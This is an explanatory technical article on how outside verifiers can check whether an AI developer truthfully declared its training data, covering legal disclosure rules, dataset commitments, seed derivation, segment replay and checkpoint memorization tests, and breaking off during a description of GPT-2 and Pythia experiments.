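# Verifying that declared training data was actually used in a training run

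## What a claim about training data says and why it needs its own check

Training-data verification means testing, from outside, whether the developer of an AI model told the truth about the data used to train it. A modern model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by running a training program on an enormous body of text, images or other material. That material largely determines what information the model can provide and what tasks it can perform, but the finished weights contain no readable list of it. Anyone who wants to know what data was used has to ask the developer, who may have reasons to give a misleading answer.

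The *developer* trains the model and makes claims about its data, and the *verifier* is an outside party that checks those claims. A *declaration* is the developer's statement of which data it used, in what order and with what settings.

Testing a model is not a substitute for knowing its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a model's capabilities can stay hidden in such tests. An auditor who knows the training data knows where to look, and can check how much data there was, whether it included texts on writing cyber-exploits, and whether it included the instruction-following examples that developers add to make a model safer. If the developer made the list up, the audit starts from false information. The problem is worse between countries, which may not believe each other at all about military systems.

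Laws in the EU and California now require some developers to declare their training data, but neither provides for anyone to compare a declaration with the training run behind it. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. This duty has covered new models since 2 August 2025 and will cover older ones by 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for the main datasets, the most heavily scraped internet domains and the amount of data in very broad ranges, but not the exact mix. The Commission's AI Office may check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The notice expressly rules out checking whether specific content went into the model. A search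 reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began in August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, which are described in the newsletter Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The statute has no penalties of its own, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it names no enforcing agency and does not mention audits. The developer xAI is challenging the statute in court.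 A judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and the appeal, argued on 18 November, was still undecided on 28 November.

A declaration as general as OpenAI's California statement would be hard to verify. The statement, which Shen and colleagues quote, lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Almost any large language model would fit that description. The checks that researchers have designed require a much more detailed *training transcript*, which contains the data themselves, the code, the settings, and copies of the model from partway through training.

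### What happens in a training run

The main experiments of Choi and colleagues are a convenient example because the training run is small and the paper gives its dimensions. The model is the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It is trained on *examples*, which here are stretches of web text measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). For each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The *loss* measures how badly those probabilities fit the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

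Training lowers the loss a little at a time. The program takes a *batch* of examples, computes their average loss, and works out the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each batch produces one update, so the GPT-2 run, which made 18,000 updates with batches of 491,520 tokens, used about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the dataset.

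The weights start at random values (*random initialization*), and the developer shuffles the training examples. Both the starting weights and the shuffle come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence, so anyone with the seed can regenerate them. The order of the examples matters because each update begins from the weights the previous one left, so changing an early batch changes every later set of weights.

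Developers of large models routinely save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights partway through training. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is a *segment*. The GPT-2 run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, giving 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. Developers also keep some examples out of training, and these *held-out data* provide a baseline. A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on than on comparable held-out text, and the gap is a sign of memorization.

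A cryptographic *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore publish a dataset's hash before training while keeping the dataset itself secret. This is called a *commitment*. If the developer later hands over different data, the verifier can hash them and see the mismatch. For large collections, developers usually use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits to every item. A commitment fixes what the files contain, but it does not show that anyone trained on them.

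### Replaying part of the run

The most direct test of a transcript is *segment replay*. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on that segment's declared data in the declared order and with the declared settings, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint in the transcript. If the declaration is true, the two sets of weights should nearly match.

The replayed weights will not match the reported ones exactly, because the chips introduce small random differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, report that two runs with the same initialization and batch order can end with very different weights when they run on different processors. The differences stay small over a short stretch, so the verifier starts each replay from a reported checkpoint and allows a tolerance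 for what remains. Jia and colleagues set theirs at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently with the same data and settings. Later work measures the gap relative to how far the weights moved in the segment.

A passed replay shows only that if the run really was at the first checkpoint, training on the declared data would have produced the second. It doesn't show how the run reached the first checkpoint. The weights there may already reflect months of training on data that the developer never mentioned, and a replay that starts from those weights will still pass.

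A transcript could falsely present the later part of one training run as the continuation of a different run. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2, switching runs after the ninth checkpoint. Seventeen of the 18 segments are genuine and would replay correctly, yet the final model was never trained on the first half of the declared data, and much of its training used data missing from the transcript. Replay exposes the falsehood only at the segment that spans the switch. That segment tends to be easy to spot, because the weights jump abruptly there and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier declared data.

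A false starting point is an even bigger problem for replay. If the weights that the developer declares as random come from a trained model, all the declared segments can be genuine because the missing history comes before the first one. Replaying a few segments tests only part of the history. To establish all of it, a verifier would need to confirm that the starting weights were random, that each segment follows from the one before without gaps, and that the last checkpoint is identical to the model in question.

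Jia and colleagues designed replay to settle disputes over stolen models, not to check data declarations. If two parties both claim to have trained an expensive model, the one that did the work will have the intermediate weights, which nobody else can guess. They called this evidence a *proof-of-learning*. To save storage, they kept only every k-th set of weights. They found that, against the forgeries they considered, an arbitrator had to check only the one or two updates with the largest weight change in each pass through the data. Later researchers found false proofs that the original scheme accepted. A thief also has reason to forge a proof only if doing so costs less than training the model.

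*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the idea to arms control. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and the difference may lie only in the code and the data, much as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Under Shavit's proposal, firmware on specialized AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors would retrieve snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for each one. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large uncounted stock. Such a system might enforce limits on total computation and bans on certain data, such as code for cybersecurity exploits. The proposal left several problems unsolved, including how to tell whether a transcript is true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud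 worked on the part of that problem that concerns data.

### Which claim is the verifier testing?

"We trained on this data" can mean different things. The table separates the claims that matter most, mostly following Choi and colleagues' list of a verifier's objectives.

| Claim | Example | Why a developer might misstate it |
|---|---|---|
| The run used this example | A safety dialogue that a regulator requires is in the training data | To avoid training on required material |
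| The run did not use this example | A particular novel is not in the training data | To hide the use of copyrighted work |
| The run used nothing else | The model began from random weights and trained only on the declared files | To hide a forbidden source, or weights taken from someone else's model |
| The run used at least this much | The developer completed all of a prescribed course of safety training | To save computation |
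| The run used at most this much | The run stayed below the size at which reporting becomes compulsory | To escape oversight |
| The run used no data of this kind | No text on writing cyber-exploits went in | To make the model look less capable than it is |

How hard it is to check a claim about training data depends mainly on who holds the evidence. When a developer claims to have used an example, or a minimum amount of data, the verifier has the examples. It can look up where each one came in the declared order and test whether the next checkpoint shows any memorization of it. The verifier is checking for *data omission*, which is declaring data that the model was not trained on.

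It is much harder to verify that the developer used nothing else. If the developer trained on undeclared data (*data addition*), the evidence is the data it withheld, and a verifier cannot test a checkpoint for memorization of a text the verifier does not have. Shen and colleagues describe the two claims with terms from search engines. Precision is whether the developer really used the disclosed data, and recall is whether the disclosed data are all the data it used. They consider recall very difficult to verify without knowing what to look for. Replaying part of the training run can help, since undeclared data change the weights in ways the declared data would not, but the verifier has to replay a segment where those data were used.

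Two other claims in the table have the same difficulty. An upper limit on the amount of data holds only if the declared amount is the whole amount. To check a claim that no data of some kind was used, the list must be complete, and someone who can recognize that kind of data must read it. A model trained from another model's weights also starts with whatever that model learned, so a complete declaration must account for the starting weights.

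The hardest claim to check is probably that a single example was excluded. The declared data must be complete down to one item, and it is unclear whether a paraphrase or translation of the novel counts as that item. A search of the declared data for exact strings would miss both. The finished model's output doesn't settle the question either. Shen and colleagues cite work in which language models reproduced a text although the training data contained none of its word sequences, so reciting a text does not prove that a model was trained on it. Models can also absorb a passage that nobody manages to make them recite.

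### The problem in formal terms

Choi and colleagues call their version of the task Proof-of-Training-Data. Write D\* for the data that the developer really used, in order, M\* for the settings, and W\* for the final weights. The settings include everything a repeat of the run would need: the model design, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the random seeds, and perhaps details of the hardware. The developer also supplies a witness J\*, some record of the computation that helps to convince the verifier. In practice J\* is the series of checkpoints. The verifier applies a procedure V, which ends in "accept" or "reject", and a valid protocol has to satisfy two inequalities:

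- For an honest transcript, Pr[V accepts (D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁.
- For every false transcript (D, M, J) with D ≠ D\* that a developer could feasibly compute, Pr[V rejects (D, M, J, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ are much smaller than one half. δ₁ is the rate of false alarms, which hardware noise makes impossible to bring to zero, and δ₂ is the chance that a lying developer passes the check. Some of the randomness comes from the verifier, which can choose unpredictably what to inspect. The developer in this model is a "covert adversary", a party that would benefit from lying but will only do it if it expects to go undetected, so the check has to make detection likely but not certain. The definition also assumes that the verifier may see the data and the weights and will keep them secret, which in practice is a lot to ask of a developer.

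The verifier could come close to satisfying the definition by repeating the entire run, segment by segment. But a government that did this for every AI developer would have to spend as much on computation as all of them combined. (A single uninterrupted repeat would not work, because accumulated noise means that no two runs return exactly the same final weights.) A useful check must use far less computation than training, and in the GPT-2 example replaying even one segment takes about an eighteenth of the computation for the full run.

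A verifier that checks only part of a training run will probably miss small lies about the data. For example, a single undeclared document of 5,000 tokens in that GPT-2 run would make up about 1% of one of the 18,000 batches. A verifier that replays one segment in 18 probably won't replay that batch, and if it does, it has to distinguish a slight change in one update from hardware noise. Small omissions are no easier to catch. A verifier that tests a random 1% of the declared examples has a 1% chance of testing any particular example that the developer left out of training.

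So no check that takes little compute strictly meets the definition, which requires rejecting any D that differs from D\*, even by one example. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristic and aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data. They say the methods cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (rare inputs that trigger hidden behaviour) when these involve only small additions. A detection rate therefore means little without the size of the lie. For example, a check may be very good at detecting that a developer hid a tenth of its data but close to useless for the novelist in the table.

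### Faithfulness and uniqueness

In practice, a protocol has to secure two properties of the transcript. *Faithfulness* means that training on the declared data produced the checkpoints. The verifier should detect any submitted checkpoints that this training could not have produced. Segment replay tests faithfulness, as do tests for memorization of the declared data, which take less compute.

*Uniqueness* requires that the developer be unable to find, even given a large amount of time, a second dataset and accompanying settings that would honestly lead to the same final weights W\*. Otherwise, the developer could train on one dataset and submit a transcript declaring another, with every segment replaying perfectly from the declared start to W\*. Replaying the whole transcript would not expose the lie, because it describes a run that could have happened. This requirement goes beyond proof-of-learning,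 because a thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes more computation than training, whereas a developer hiding a forbidden dataset may accept the extra computation.

Uniqueness has to come from rules that bind the developer before training, because no inspection afterward can establish it. Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive the random initial weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, so that changing the declared data in any way changes both unpredictably.

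How much a prescribed random start rules out depends on how many different places training can end up. For a simple linear model, it rules out very little, because given enough data, training arrives at nearly the same weights from any start. In a neural network, however, the hidden units are interchangeable, so a layer with b of them has b! arrangements (b × (b − 1) × … × 1) that compute exactly the same function with the weights in different positions. Training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of these arrangements. If they lie far apart, a developer who needs to end near one particular set of weights W\* would have to try an enormous number of starts.

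That "if" matters because Choi and colleagues present the argument as an informal sketch and give a case where it fails. A network whose training labels are all zero can end with all its weights at zero from every start, and then the arrangements coincide. They leave open which conditions exclude such cases. The rule also does not cover reinforcement learning. The developer can only derive a start and an order from a dataset that exists before training begins, and in reinforcement learning there is no such dataset because the model learns from its own attempts at a task.

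## Committing to the dataset before training starts

If a developer hands over its training data only after the run, it has had months to decide which data to hand over. Publishing a commitment to the dataset before the first update prevents this. Hashing the files takes little compute and uses standard tools, but it is harder to decide exactly what to hash and to connect the hashes to the run.

### From documents to a published root

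The developer first has to decide whether one item is a document, a sequence of tokens as the model receives it, or a whole batch. A novelist who wants to know whether her book was used would prefer documents, while a verifier who plans to replay segments would prefer token sequences. Developers usually join documents and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so one piece may hold the end of one web page and the beginning of another. In the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, a batch holds 480 sequences and the whole run about 8.6 million, assuming that model's usual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Shen and colleagues write that, for data disclosures in general, a finer unit makes the record more meaningful but takes more computation.

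Next, the developer hashes each item, typically with SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes. Developer and verifier must agree on the exact file format, because even an extra space at the end of a document produces an unrelated hash. The hash can cover more than the text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) hashes each labelled audio sample's identifier and label together with the hashes of its files, so changing a single label changes the commitment to the whole dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the item's source, its licence and a hash that records how the developer preprocessed it. The developer then can't change the declared licence without being detected, but the original declaration may still be false.

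*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) defines the two properties of a good commitment. It is *binding* if nobody can feasibly open it to two different contents, and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the content. A bare hash is binding but hides poorly when outsiders can guess the content. For example, anyone who owns a novel can hash it and check whether the result is among the developer's hashes. The usual remedy is to mix a random value into each item before hashing and reveal that value only when opening the item.

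The developer then combines the hashes into a Merkle tree. With four documents whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and with ∘ for joining two strings end to end, the tree is:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄)

To prove that the third document is in the tree, the developer gives the verifier the document, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the document to get h₃, joins h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, joins h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks that the final hash equals the published root. The hashes h₄ and h₁₂ form an *inclusion proof*, which contains one hash for each level of the tree.

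Inclusion proofs are short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. A billion documents need 30 levels (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), so a proof contains the document and 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes of hashes. The developer must store the whole tree, which takes about 69 GB when full, compared with terabytes for a billion web pages. The verifier needs to keep only the 32-byte root. In Choi and colleagues' accounting, the developer and verifier each hash the dataset once, which adds too little computation to show in the overall figure.

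The root also needs a date that the developer cannot alter. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes recording it in an append-only log, such as git (a version-control system), a blockchain, or Certificate Transparency (the public logs that record website certificates). Git helps only if outsiders keep copies, because a developer can rewrite the history of a repository it controls. In the same design, the training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if the result differs from the committed root. This check protects an honest developer from someone tampering with its files, but it gives no assurance to a verifier who distrusts the developer, because the developer runs the program.

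Blockchain schemes publish only the Merkle roots and store the large files elsewhere. In *OVIG* (2026), a model's owner hires another party to train it. Before training starts, the owner puts the roots of the dataset and the starting model on a blockchain and publishes a task description that fixes the random seeds, the data order and the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each stage). This suits cases where the owner is honest but the trainer may cut corners. When the developer itself is under suspicion, a seed it chose freely gives less assurance, even if it published the seed before training.

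A neutral platform could do the hashing instead. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that receives the developer's files, runs the training itself, hashes the dataset and the resulting model, and signs a record of the job. Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, for small jobs lasting between 13 seconds and four minutes. Because the platform feeds the files to the training program, its record covers the data used in training, which a developer's own commitment cannot do. However, the verifier must trust the platform, and developers cannot run their own code. The prototype also accepts only a few pre-approved types of training, which is very different from how companies build large models.

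### What the root leaves open

A root fixes which files the developer declared and shows that it had chosen them by a certain date. The developer could still publish the root of one dataset and train on another, and every inclusion proof would succeed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying data owners, shows how easy it is to confuse declaring a dataset with training on it. It describes the root as binding the trainer to the exact dataset "used", but it also states, accurately, that its cryptographic layer establishes the integrity of records, not the correctness of training. A developer could also publish many roots and choose among them afterward, so the register should link each run to one root before the run starts.

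Proving that a document is absent is harder than proving that it is included. In an ordinary Merkle tree, the developer would have to reveal every leaf (the hashes at the bottom) to show that a particular novel is missing. If the developer sorts the leaves by hash value, they only need to reveal the two leaves on either side of where the novel's hash would be. If those leaves are adjacent, the novel is not in the tree. For a billion documents, this takes two inclusion proofs totalling just under 2 kB. The method works only if the leaves really are in order. The verifier can confirm this without reading any documents by taking all the leaf hashes (about 34 GB), checking their order and rebuilding the root.

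This method conflicts with hiding, because if every leaf contains a random value, nobody can work out where the hash of a missing novel would belong. *Zero-knowledge sets*, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian, solve this by letting the holder of a committed set prove whether an item is in it without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, applies them to the case of a bank that suspects a company of training on the bank's customer records. The bank and the company each publish a commitment, and the protocol checks every training sample against the bank's set without revealing the records to the auditor. The check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per sample, whatever the size of the set. At that rate, a billion samples would need 20 TB and about 52 days of computing time, so the method is better suited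 to small datasets or a few disputed items.

A developer that keeps one tree in sorted order for absence proofs and another in training order must show that both hold the same data. With plain hashes, the verifier can compare the two lists of leaves. A similar problem is harder to solve in Sharma's protocol, which uses two mathematically different commitments to the training data and assumes that they agree. Sharma's thesis lists proving this agreement as the highest priority for future work.

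Even a perfect absence proof rules out only exact copies. If the developer trained on a version of the novel with one comma changed, the proof will still correctly show that the original is absent. Shen and colleagues call membership in a dataset an inherently fuzzy concept. They note that a US court allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data, and that an inspector without technical training might just search for exact strings. They call for definitions of membership that tolerate small changes to a text, and for probabilistic definitions.

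Some of the difficulty comes only from the boundaries between items, and better hashing can remove that part. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines a secure hash with a rolling hash, which can be updated with little computation as a window slides along a text. A verifier can then check any fragment of the training data, including an excerpt that starts in the middle of an item. This check would still miss paraphrases, which can only be found by searching the text itself with methods that compare meaning. The commitment ensures that the developer cannot change the text before that search.

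### Deriving the seed from the data

Choi and colleagues' rule connects the commitment to the run by making the developer compute the random seed from the dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples in some initial listing, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the developer chooses, which allows several experiments on the same data. Two public pseudorandom generators then turn s into the starting weights, W₀ = G_r(s), and the data order, S = G_p(s). The developer can hold out the last examples in this order, so it does not choose the held-out data by hand either.

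Changing one bit of one example gives that example a completely different hash. This changes the input to the outer hash and produces an unrelated seed, from which the generators produce unrelated weights and an unrelated order. Suppose the developer of the GPT-2 model declares a dataset that differs from the real one in a single document. In the order derived from the false dataset, each sequence falls in an effectively random segment, so only about one in 18 would land in the segment where the model was actually trained on it. The prescribed starting weights would also be wrong.

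The verifier can check the starting weights directly by recomputing the seed, running the generator and comparing the result with the first checkpoint in the transcript. To check that training followed the prescribed order, the verifier needs a statistical test of what each checkpoint has memorized. This test can only place an example within a segment between checkpoints, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data. With only one per pass, every example would fall in the same segment under any order.

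The verifier needs only the documents' hashes to recompute the seed, but for a billion documents the hashes still take up 34 GB. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree instead, which would let the developer reveal only the documents the verifier asks for. The verifier could then compute the seed from the 32-byte root and s_rand, and use inclusion proofs to check individual documents.

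The rule also makes the developer commit to the data before it knows what the weights will be when each example is used. This prevents it from forging a record by looking at the weights and then picking examples that fit a particular update. In theory, a developer could still cheat with data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction from almost any starting point, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to produce such data. They also treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, an idealized function that gives a fresh random output for every new input. Under that assumption, a developer can find two seeds with similar results only by repeated guessing. No real hash function fully meets this ideal, and they leave finding a realistic replacement to future work.

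The rule does not detect added data. If the developer follows the prescribed order but also mixes in undeclared data, the seed, the starting weights and the order will all pass verification, so finding the addition requires replay.

### Could a second dataset lead to the same model?

Suppose the developer trained on D\* and reached the weights W\*, but wants to declare a different dataset D. Changing the dataset changes the seed, and therefore the random initial weights. For the false declaration to pass a complete replay, training on D from those initial weights, in the prescribed order, would have to end within the verifier's tolerance of W\*. Choi and colleagues use the interchangeability of hidden units to argue that nobody can feasibly arrange this.

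1. Rearranging the hidden units of a layer leaves the network's output unchanged. If M₂ and M₁ are the weights leading into and out of the layer, σ is the nonlinear function applied to each unit, and F is a matrix that only reorders units, then M₁Fᵀσ(FM₂x) = M₁σ(M₂x) for every input x.
2. Training preserves the rearrangement. If the start W₀ leads to the final weights W_f, then the rearranged start P(W₀) leads to P(W_f), because gradients and updates reorder in the same way as the weights. This holds for all the common training methods.
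3. The usual random initializations are just as likely to produce P(W₀) as W₀. A run is therefore just as likely to end at P(W_f) as at W_f.
4. Suppose that k of these possible end points all lie more than 2r from one another. Then a target A can be within r of only one of them. If A is within r of B, its distance from any other end point C is at least ‖C − B‖ − ‖A − B‖, which is more than 2r − r = r. The chance of ending within r of A is therefore at most about 1 in k.

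If k grows faster than any polynomial in the number of weights, no feasible number of attempts will be enough. The total number of arrangements is large enough. For a single layer of 3,072 hidden units, the width in the smallest GPT-2, that number has more than 9,000 digits. But k counts only arrangements that are far apart, and swapping two units with similar weights barely changes the network's weights. The argument depends on k being enormous because the 32-bit limit on s_rand gives little protection by itself. It allows about 4.3 billion seeds for each dataset, and every small change to the dataset allows another 4.3 billion.

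The argument still has the two exceptions already mentioned, linear models and networks trained on all-zero labels. With a linear model, a developer could declare a slightly altered dataset, follow the seed rule honestly, and arrive at nearly the same weights. This probably isn't true of large language models, since Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which large networks ended training with many different sets of weights. To check a particular model, a verifier could rearrange its final weight matrices and measure how far the rearranged copies are from the original.

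Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, also weakens the argument. The starting weights come from the existing model, so the seed can determine only the order of the data.

A false record might instead keep the genuine checkpoints and misstate only the data behind certain updates. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that batches from two datasets drawn from the same distribution can stand in for each other approaches 1 as the batches grow without limit. In practice, such substitutions are much easier to detect. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the differences that hardware and software cause when someone repeats an update, for several kinds of network trained on tables, images and text. Substitute batches produced by published methods missed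 the true update by far more, often by several orders of magnitude. A verifier that sets its tolerance near the measured noise would reject them.

They also asked whether a different batch could give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, this means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. The main difficulty is finding a solution that is also valid data, such as an image whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255. They conjecture that this may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, a very simple model. This is unproven, and better methods of finding such batches may appear. The seed rule gives separate protection because replacing even one example changes the seed, so the record fails before anyone compares gradients.

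### Instalments, repeats and fixed orders

Few large training runs use one dataset that the developer finished in advance, shuffled once and read once. When data arrive in instalments, Choi and colleagues have the developer compute a new seed for each instalment and continue training in the order the seed gives. Each instalment must be large enough that the developer cannot search through the possible orders. Twelve examples, for instance, have only about 479 million orders, fewer than the 4.3 billion values of s_rand, so the developer could probably obtain whichever order it liked. The formula does not link an instalment to the one before, so the developer should also publish a dated root for each.

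The same approach can handle data that the developer chooses after training starts. A developer who decides to add more mathematics or drop a corrupted file can publish a new root before training on the revised data. The verifier then has a dated commitment for each stage, although the later ones do not show what the developer intended at the beginning. The approach does not help with reinforcement learning, whose data do not exist in advance.

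Repeated passes cause few problems, because the generator can produce an order that includes each example several times. It can also follow a randomized curriculum, in which the kind of data changes over the run but the order within each stage is random. If the order is completely fixed, such as from the shortest document to the longest, the verifier loses one of its two checks because the order no longer depends on a hash of the data. The seed still determines the starting weights.

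Developers who mainly want to control the mixture can do so without fixing the order. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* derives each batch from a seed and the step number, and lets the developer or a regulator set quotas for each pass, such as a maximum number of examples in each language. The quotas require that Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ, where eₜ marks the items drawn at step t, M sorts items into categories and γ lists the quotas. The developer can prove that the run stayed within the quotas without revealing which items it drew.

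### Adding the architecture and the starting weights

A dataset root leaves the developer free to change everything else about the declared run. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the developer publish a single value covering the model design and the starting weights as well:

h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(w₀) )

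Again, ∥ means joining strings. The file *arch_spec* describes one complete training step, including the layers, the optimizer, the numerical precision, the batch size and the seed for shuffling. The developer keeps this file private, and the auditor sees only its hash. The developer can also add a hash of promises about the run, such as a limit on the amount of computation or on the share of data that a public classifier flags.

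Their *genesis proof* then ties the published value to a real computation. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset only after publication, so the developer cannot prepare the computation in advance. The developer runs one full training step from the committed starting weights on the examples at those positions. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof (one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement) that the examples sit at those positions in the committed dataset and that the step followed arch_spec. The proof covers only this first step, and the rest of the run relies on further commitments at every step.

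The system does not exist yet. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They consider the zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of gradients) the riskiest part, since nobody has produced one for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. Publishing h_commit does not require this system and would be possible today.

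Committing to the starting weights does not show that they are random. A developer could commit to the weights of an already trained model, and the genesis proof would still succeed. The seed rule prevents this because the verifier can use it to compute exactly what the starting weights have to be. h_commit also fixes settings that the seed formula leaves out, so the two work well together, provided the developer derives the shuffling seed in arch_spec from the data instead of choosing it.

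### Noticing a commitment made after the fact

A timestamp proves that a root existed on a certain date, but not that training began later. A developer could publish a root months into a run and announce that training is about to start, and the log entry would look normal.

The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of when the run began. Peigné and colleagues point out that without outside evidence, every commitment comes from the developer, who could produce consistent records of a computation that never took place. They prefer a device that the auditor owns and installs on the network between the developer's machines, where it hashes the traffic during training. If the device recorded training traffic before the date of the root, the commitment was late. The root's date is also suspect if any checkpoint in the transcript has an earlier date.

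The seed rule can expose a late commitment without any dates. If the run was already under way when the developer fixed the declared dataset, the real starting weights have practically no chance of matching the seed. The developer could instead declare the weights that the seed requires, but the run's first checkpoint would not have come from those weights, and replaying the first segment would reveal the mismatch. It therefore makes sense for the verifier to always replay the first segment rather than leave it to random sampling.

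The verifier should choose which documents to open only after the developer has published the root of the dataset commitment, so that the developer cannot tailor the dataset to the check. Luck and colleagues showed a similar weakness in cryptographic certificates for model properties such as accuracy and fairness. A certificate can be formally valid but misleading if the developer knew the test data before committing to a model. In one experiment, a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly affected, and several did not describe the procedure in enough detail to determine whether they were vulnerable.

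Peigné and colleagues also have the verifier commit, before training, to the random seed that will select the points to inspect. The verifier reveals the seed only after signing off the developer's finished record. This prevents the developer from predicting which points will be checked and the verifier from changing them later. If the developer does not open a selected item by the deadline, the verifier counts it as a failed check and does not draw a replacement.

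## Testing saved checkpoints for memory of the declared data

Once the developer has committed to its data and their order, the verifier must check whether the training run followed them. Choi and colleagues found evidence of this in the checkpoints, which the verifier can check with far less computation than replaying every segment would take. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it did not train on. A verifier who has the declared data can test whether this improvement appears at the point in the run where the declared order implies it should.

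The effect occurs because each update lowers the loss on one batch. Part of the change improves the model's predictions of text in general, and part helps only with the examples in that batch. Later updates on other batches gradually overwrite the batch-specific part, a process researchers call forgetting.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers inserted passages containing new facts into the training data. The probability the model assigned to those facts rose as soon as it had trained on a batch containing the passage, then fell when the passage did not recur. The rise was largest for the exact wording, but rewordings also became more probable. A rise is therefore evidence that the model trained on a text or something very close to it.

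### Scores, jumps and heatmaps

Choi and colleagues measure the effect with a *memorization score*. For an example d and a set of weights W, it is:

m(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data at W) − (loss on d at W)

The score is positive when the model predicts d better than it predicts the average held-out example. A single score says little, because some texts are easier than others. A nursery rhyme might have a low loss whether or not the developer used it, and a table of random digits will have a high one. It is more useful to see how the score changes over one segment. If Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i, the *jump* is:

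Δm(d, i) = m(d, Wᵢ) − m(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

The jump in an example's score equals the fall in its own loss minus the average fall on held-out data. Suppose the loss on one example falls from 3.50 to 3.38 during a segment, while the average held-out loss falls from 3.40 to 3.35. The score rises from −0.10 to −0.03, so the jump is 0.07. The model improved on all text during the segment, which accounts for 0.05 of the example's improvement. The other 0.07 suggests that the developer trained on this example in particular.

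To see the whole run at once, the verifier can draw a heatmap with a row for each segment and a column for each checkpoint. Each cell holds the average score of that segment's data at that checkpoint. If the declaration is true, the scores in a row stay near the held-out level until the model trains on the segment, peak at the next checkpoint, and then slowly decline, so the peaks form a diagonal line. The verifier only needs to score a small sample from each segment, at a few checkpoints before and after the model trains on it, to see whether the peak is in the right place.

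### The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments

Choi and colleagues looked for the diagonal in the GPT-2 run described earlier, which had 124 million weights and 18 segments. The learning rate in that run rose for the first 2,000 updates, then fell gradually to a tenth of its peak.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI published many intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, which together make up most of a training transcript. The team used the versions with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and took checkpoints from stretches near the beginning, middle and end of training.

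In the GPT-2 run, the average score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. This pattern disappeared when the researchers assigned the data to segments in a different random order, so it depends on when the model trained on each example. The pattern also appeared in a run that made two passes through the same data in different orders.

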